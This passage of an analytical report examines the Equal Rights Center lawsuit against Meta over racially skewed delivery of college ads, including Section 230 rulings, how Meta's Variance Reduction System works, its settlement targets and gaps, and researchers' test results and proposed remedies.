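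Other judges have set the limits of Section 230 differently. In 2024, a federal judge in California held that it protected most of the Meta features that state governments had called unfair in a suit over harm to children (the order is available from FindLaw). The highest court of Massachusetts ruled against Meta in a similar case in April 2026, because the claims concerned Meta's own conduct. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) accused that court of "results-oriented decision-making" for reinterpreting the statute from scratch after more than a thousand earlier cases.

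The college ads case is easier to defend against this criticism than most. A duty not to sort customers by race applies to any business, whether or not it publishes anything, and does not depend on an ad's content. In its brief, Meta proposes asking whether a company would have to monitor third-party content to meet its duty. To balance the delivery of college ads, Meta would have to identify them but not judge whether they were acceptable. A higher court could still reject Williams's view entirely if it regards delivery as publishing.

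Her ruling does not settle the question even in Washington. She noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the D.C. Court of Appeals had decided it, and that neither side had asked her to depart from Kravitz's approach. Meta's June 2026 brief cites no helpful Court of Appeals decision on Section 230, though Meta had every reason to cite one.

In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against the parts of the states' case it had lost. The court treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not as a right to avoid being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objected that the law's main value is in ending bad cases early, before they become expensive. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind D.C. courts.

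### Why the case could matter

David Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, called the lawsuit the first challenge to Meta over discrimination in education ads, and one of few cases to focus solely on ad delivery. Brody is not a neutral observer, having headed the lawyers who researched and prepared the case while working at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, receives money from Meta. Brody mainly argues that as federal agencies withdraw from civil rights enforcement, state attorneys general and private groups can use local consumer protection laws instead. Unfair trade practice claims also have their own legal test, so they might survive even if courts narrow disparate impact.

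Brody also answers Meta's relevance argument with *Henderson v. United States* (1950). In that case, a railway had limited the dining-car seats open to Black passengers and justified this by pointing to low demand. The Supreme Court held that serving similar people on average was "no answer to the particular passenger" who was refused a seat. Brody argues that, by the same reasoning, Meta can't withhold an ad from a Black user on the grounds that other Black users are less likely to click on it.

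The principle fits well, but the facts are less similar. The passenger in *Henderson* asked for a seat and did not get one, whereas people don't ask to see ads. Meta also leaves out most of the eligible people of every race because the advertiser's budget runs out. The audit found a difference in the odds of seeing an ad, and the D.C. courts have not yet decided whether unequal odds amount to a denial of "full and equal enjoyment".

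Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by 14 August 2025 and both sides to propose a schedule by 2 September. In September 2026, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law listed no further ruling on its web page about the case, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*.

If the case continues, the Equal Rights Center can ask Meta for material the auditors never had, including its predictions for each ad and its internal research on race. Meta would probably resist. In the District's case about children, the company asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to undo orders to disclose communications about its internal research, and the court refused in July 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

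## Meta's Variance Reduction System and whether it would fix college ads

If the Equal Rights Center wins its case, the D.C. court could order Meta to stop delivering college ads by race, and Meta would need a way to comply. Meta already has a system for narrowing racial gaps in who sees ads for housing, jobs and credit, but at the time of the audit it didn't cover college ads.

### The housing settlement

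The Variance Reduction System (VRS) resulted from the federal housing case that Meta settled in 2022. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination and referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June. A federal court in New York approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed.

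That is a trivial sum for Meta, and the changes to its software mattered more. The Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists them. For housing ads, Meta stopped using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing audience, and it removed targeting options directly related to traits the Act protects. It also agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in ad delivery. Meta launched that system, VRS, for housing ads in January 2023, when the two sides agreed on numerical targets. By October it had extended VRS to US job and credit ads, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The settlement did not require that extension.

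### How VRS works

VRS compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, the users who fit the ad's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the last 30 days. For each demographic group, the eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions the eligible audience received in those 30 days, so someone who saw 200 ads counts twice as much as someone who saw 100. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

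variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Meta's use of "variance" differs from the standard statistical one. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and an ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, which means one in ten impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

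Meta sorts users into four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else. It uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate, from a user's surname and postcode, the probability that they belong to each group. If that probability is at least 50% for a group, Meta assigns the user to it. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

While the ad runs, Meta keeps measuring the variance and changes its bids to reduce it. A machine learning model raises or lowers the bid for a given user by a factor called the VRS multiplier. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender.

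The invented ad from earlier had a total value of five cents for group X and three cents for group Y, and reached 500 and 300 people respectively. If VRS halves the $2 bid for group X, the total value for that group falls to three cents ($1 × 0.02 plus one cent), and the ad reaches 300 people from each group. If VRS instead doubles the bid for group Y, the total value for that group rises to five cents, and the ad reaches 500 people from each. Both changes remove the gap, but the first shows the ad to fewer people and the second bids more of the advertiser's money. The advertiser doesn't see the multiplier or how much it cost.

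### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement's targets concern coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance stays within a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the final targets with Meta's results from May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | Target coverage | Reported coverage |
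|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets rose in stages. For the first reporting period, only 72.2% of these ads had to have a race variance of 10% or less, and Guidehouse put the actual figure at 77.2%. Even the final target of 81% sets no limit on the race variance of the other 19%.

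Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed it and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. For each report, Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results in 2024 matched Meta's exactly. It had no data on individual users, so it tested the earlier steps, such as estimating race, on its own synthetic data. In those tests, the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice.

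Guidehouse's review checks Meta's arithmetic well but is weaker at verifying the counts behind it. In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs. It might have been able to get more, since the Justice Department said Meta had to make available any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes over what that included.

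### Gaps in the settlement's terms

Imana and colleagues explain that Meta could meet every target without showing housing ads to any more people. One reason is that the settlement's targets are based on impressions. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender gets half the impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

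Every ad also counts equally toward coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet its targets by applying VRS mainly to small advertisers. To estimate how many impressions this would leave out, the researchers used a sample of almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for those. The largest 19% of the ads had 78.9% of the impressions. If impressions are distributed similarly among housing ads, Meta could meet the 81% target for race without applying VRS to nearly four fifths of impressions. The researchers present this as a hypothetical and have no evidence that Meta has done it.

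The terms also permit levelling down, in which the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. The halved bid in the example above does this. The settlement doesn't require the total number of impressions to stay constant.

### Testing VRS with real ads

To find out what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They switched VRS on by declaring the ad a housing ad. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for six other things, which they could run with or without the label: a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product, Arizona State University and Colorado State University. They tested each of the six for race and for gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs of ads, and spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours.

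The two copies went to separate random audiences so that they would not bid against each other. This makes the control slightly weaker than in the college audit, because the copies could face different rival advertisers.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio either. The researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% White. This is a little circular, since ads adjusted by VRS will tend to be close to their own average. However, a separate check gave almost the same answer. The uploaded lists were half Black, but Meta could match fewer of the Black voters to accounts, so about 43% of the matched users were Black.

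VRS worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 tests, it reduced race variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. Six of the tests used the ads for Arizona State and Colorado State, so VRS can change who sees a college ad when it is turned on. Gender variance was mostly small even without VRS.

The improvement had drawbacks for both advertisers and users. On average, VRS cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less.

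VRS also had a much weaker effect on employment and credit ads, where Meta had adopted it voluntarily. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black with no declaration, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as employment or credit, and about 43–44% when they declared it as housing. The test covered only one ad on three audiences, but the pattern fits Meta's legal obligations, because the coverage targets bind it only for housing.

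### Splitting the budget

The extra cost seems to come from Meta's design. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method on the same six ads, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In 36 comparisons with VRS, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

The researchers note that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach than another. Most advertisers also don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS. The researchers think this would take little engineering, since Meta already sells tools that divide budgets automatically. But allocating money by race uses race more explicitly than adjusting bids with a model that doesn't take race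 as an input, so it may be more open to a legal challenge as disparate treatment.

Splitting would shrink the gap for college ads but might not close it. If Meta predicts that Black users are more likely to click on Strayer's ad, each dollar will still tend to buy more Black viewers for Strayer than for Colorado State.

### What VRS would do to college ads

The researchers did not test VRS on a for-profit college's ad, but its formula can be used for a rough calculation. In one of the audit's tests with realistic ads, about 55% of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad were Black, compared with 43% for the public college's ad. With only two racial groups, the variance is the difference between the Black share of the eligible audience and the Black share of the people who saw the ad. If the eligible audience were 50% Black, the variances would be about 0.05 and 0.07. Both ads would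 pass the 10% test, despite the 12-point gap between them.

This can happen because VRS compares each ad with its eligible audience, whereas the audit compares two ads with each other. Under a 10% limit, two ads with the same audience can both pass while differing by up to 20 points, if one is above the eligible ratio and the other is below it. Under a 5% limit, they can differ by up to 10 points, more than twice the average skew in the audit's neutral ads.

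The 50% figure is an assumption and is probably too high. The audit also used lists that were half Black, and if Meta matched them as unevenly as it did in 2025, the eligible ratio would have been closer to 42%. The for-profit ad's variance would then be 0.13, which fails the test, and the public ad's would be 0.01. Both ads pass only if the eligible ratio is between 45% and 53% Black. Even at 42%, VRS could satisfy the test by lowering the for-profit ad's audience to 52% Black, which would leave a nine-point gap between the two ads.

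In practice VRS usually did better than the test required. If it treated a for-profit college's ad as it treated the hair product ad declared as housing, the Black share of the ad's audience would end up within a couple of points of the eligible ratio. The public college's ad would be close to the same figure, so most of the gap would disappear. The version that Meta applies to jobs and credit would do far less. It removed only about a quarter of the hair product ad's distance from 42%, and at that rate a gap of 12 points would shrink to about nine. The effect on college ads would therefore depend more on how strictly Meta applied VRS than on whether it extended VRS to education.

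The calculation also assumes that Black and White users saw each ad equally often, because the audit counted people and VRS counts impressions. Errors in estimating race could also hide a skew from Meta. The errors that Imana and colleagues found among North Carolina voters would make a variance of 0.13 look like about 0.05, and the ad would appear to comply. VRS still corrected delivery in the 2025 tests, which used voters' self-reported race, so such errors did not keep it from working there.

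Real colleges also choose their own audiences. If a for-profit college aimed its ads at an audience that was 70% Black, VRS would steer delivery toward that same percentage.

Levelling down would be a loss for a public college's ad, since fewer people would see it, but for a for-profit college with poor results, a cut in Black users' exposure would be welcome even if nobody else saw the ad more. VRS cannot distinguish between the two cases.

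### Other proposed remedies

Some of the proposals from Imana and colleagues would repair VRS. Meta would measure variance by the number of people reached, meet its targets separately for large and small advertisers, and keep total impressions from falling. The researchers also suggest that Meta share the cost with advertisers and give auditors privacy-protected access to the scores that decide auctions.

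Coverage is the more basic problem for colleges. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) sets out minimum standards for a fair system, with feedback from Korolova and Imana. These standards would extend protection to education, insurance and health care, and to traits other than race and gender. Ebadolahi also wants fairness goals that don't depend on past ad delivery. The eligible ratio fails that standard because it gives more weight to people Meta has recently shown more ads.

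A more direct approach would be to stop predicting who will click. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance optimisation for high-stakes ads, naming housing, employment and credit. If Meta did the same for college ads, Black and White users who opted out would no longer get different scores because of what Meta expects them to click on. Colleges would probably get fewer clicks for their money, and the overall skew would change little unless many users found the setting and used it.

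When Meta introduced VRS, it acknowledged that even without sensitive targeting options, people's interests and activity "could affect how ads are distributed to different demographic groups". It said the goal was for housing, employment and credit ads to reach an audience that "more closely reflects" the eligible one. Its response to the college audit did not commit to extending VRS to education ads. Korolova told The Intercept that Meta had not engaged with the researchers directly and did not seem to have extended its efforts to other areas of life opportunity.

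### Whether VRS still runs, and for which ads

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether it did. The department's page on the case was last updated in January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report it lists is from October 2024, revised that December. It is therefore unclear whether Meta still runs VRS or aims for the same targets.

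Meta applies VRS to ads that advertisers declare in certain special categories, and education is not a special category. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer page updated in May 2026, lists housing, employment, financial products and services, and politics. A college with an ordinary ad must therefore choose "none". Meta has been willing to widen the list, since the financial category replaced credit in January 2025. A copy of Meta's ad policy that ConductAtlas captured on 9 July 2026, after the oversight date, still required declarations for housing, employment and financial ads. Neither document mentions VRS.

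Adding education to the list would limit how colleges could target their ads. Advertisers in the housing, employment and financial categories cannot choose an age range or gender in the United States, or target an area smaller than a 15-mile radius. A college that now aims its ads at recent school leavers would have to include everyone aged 18 and over in its target audience, and Meta's delivery algorithms would have even more influence over who saw the ads.
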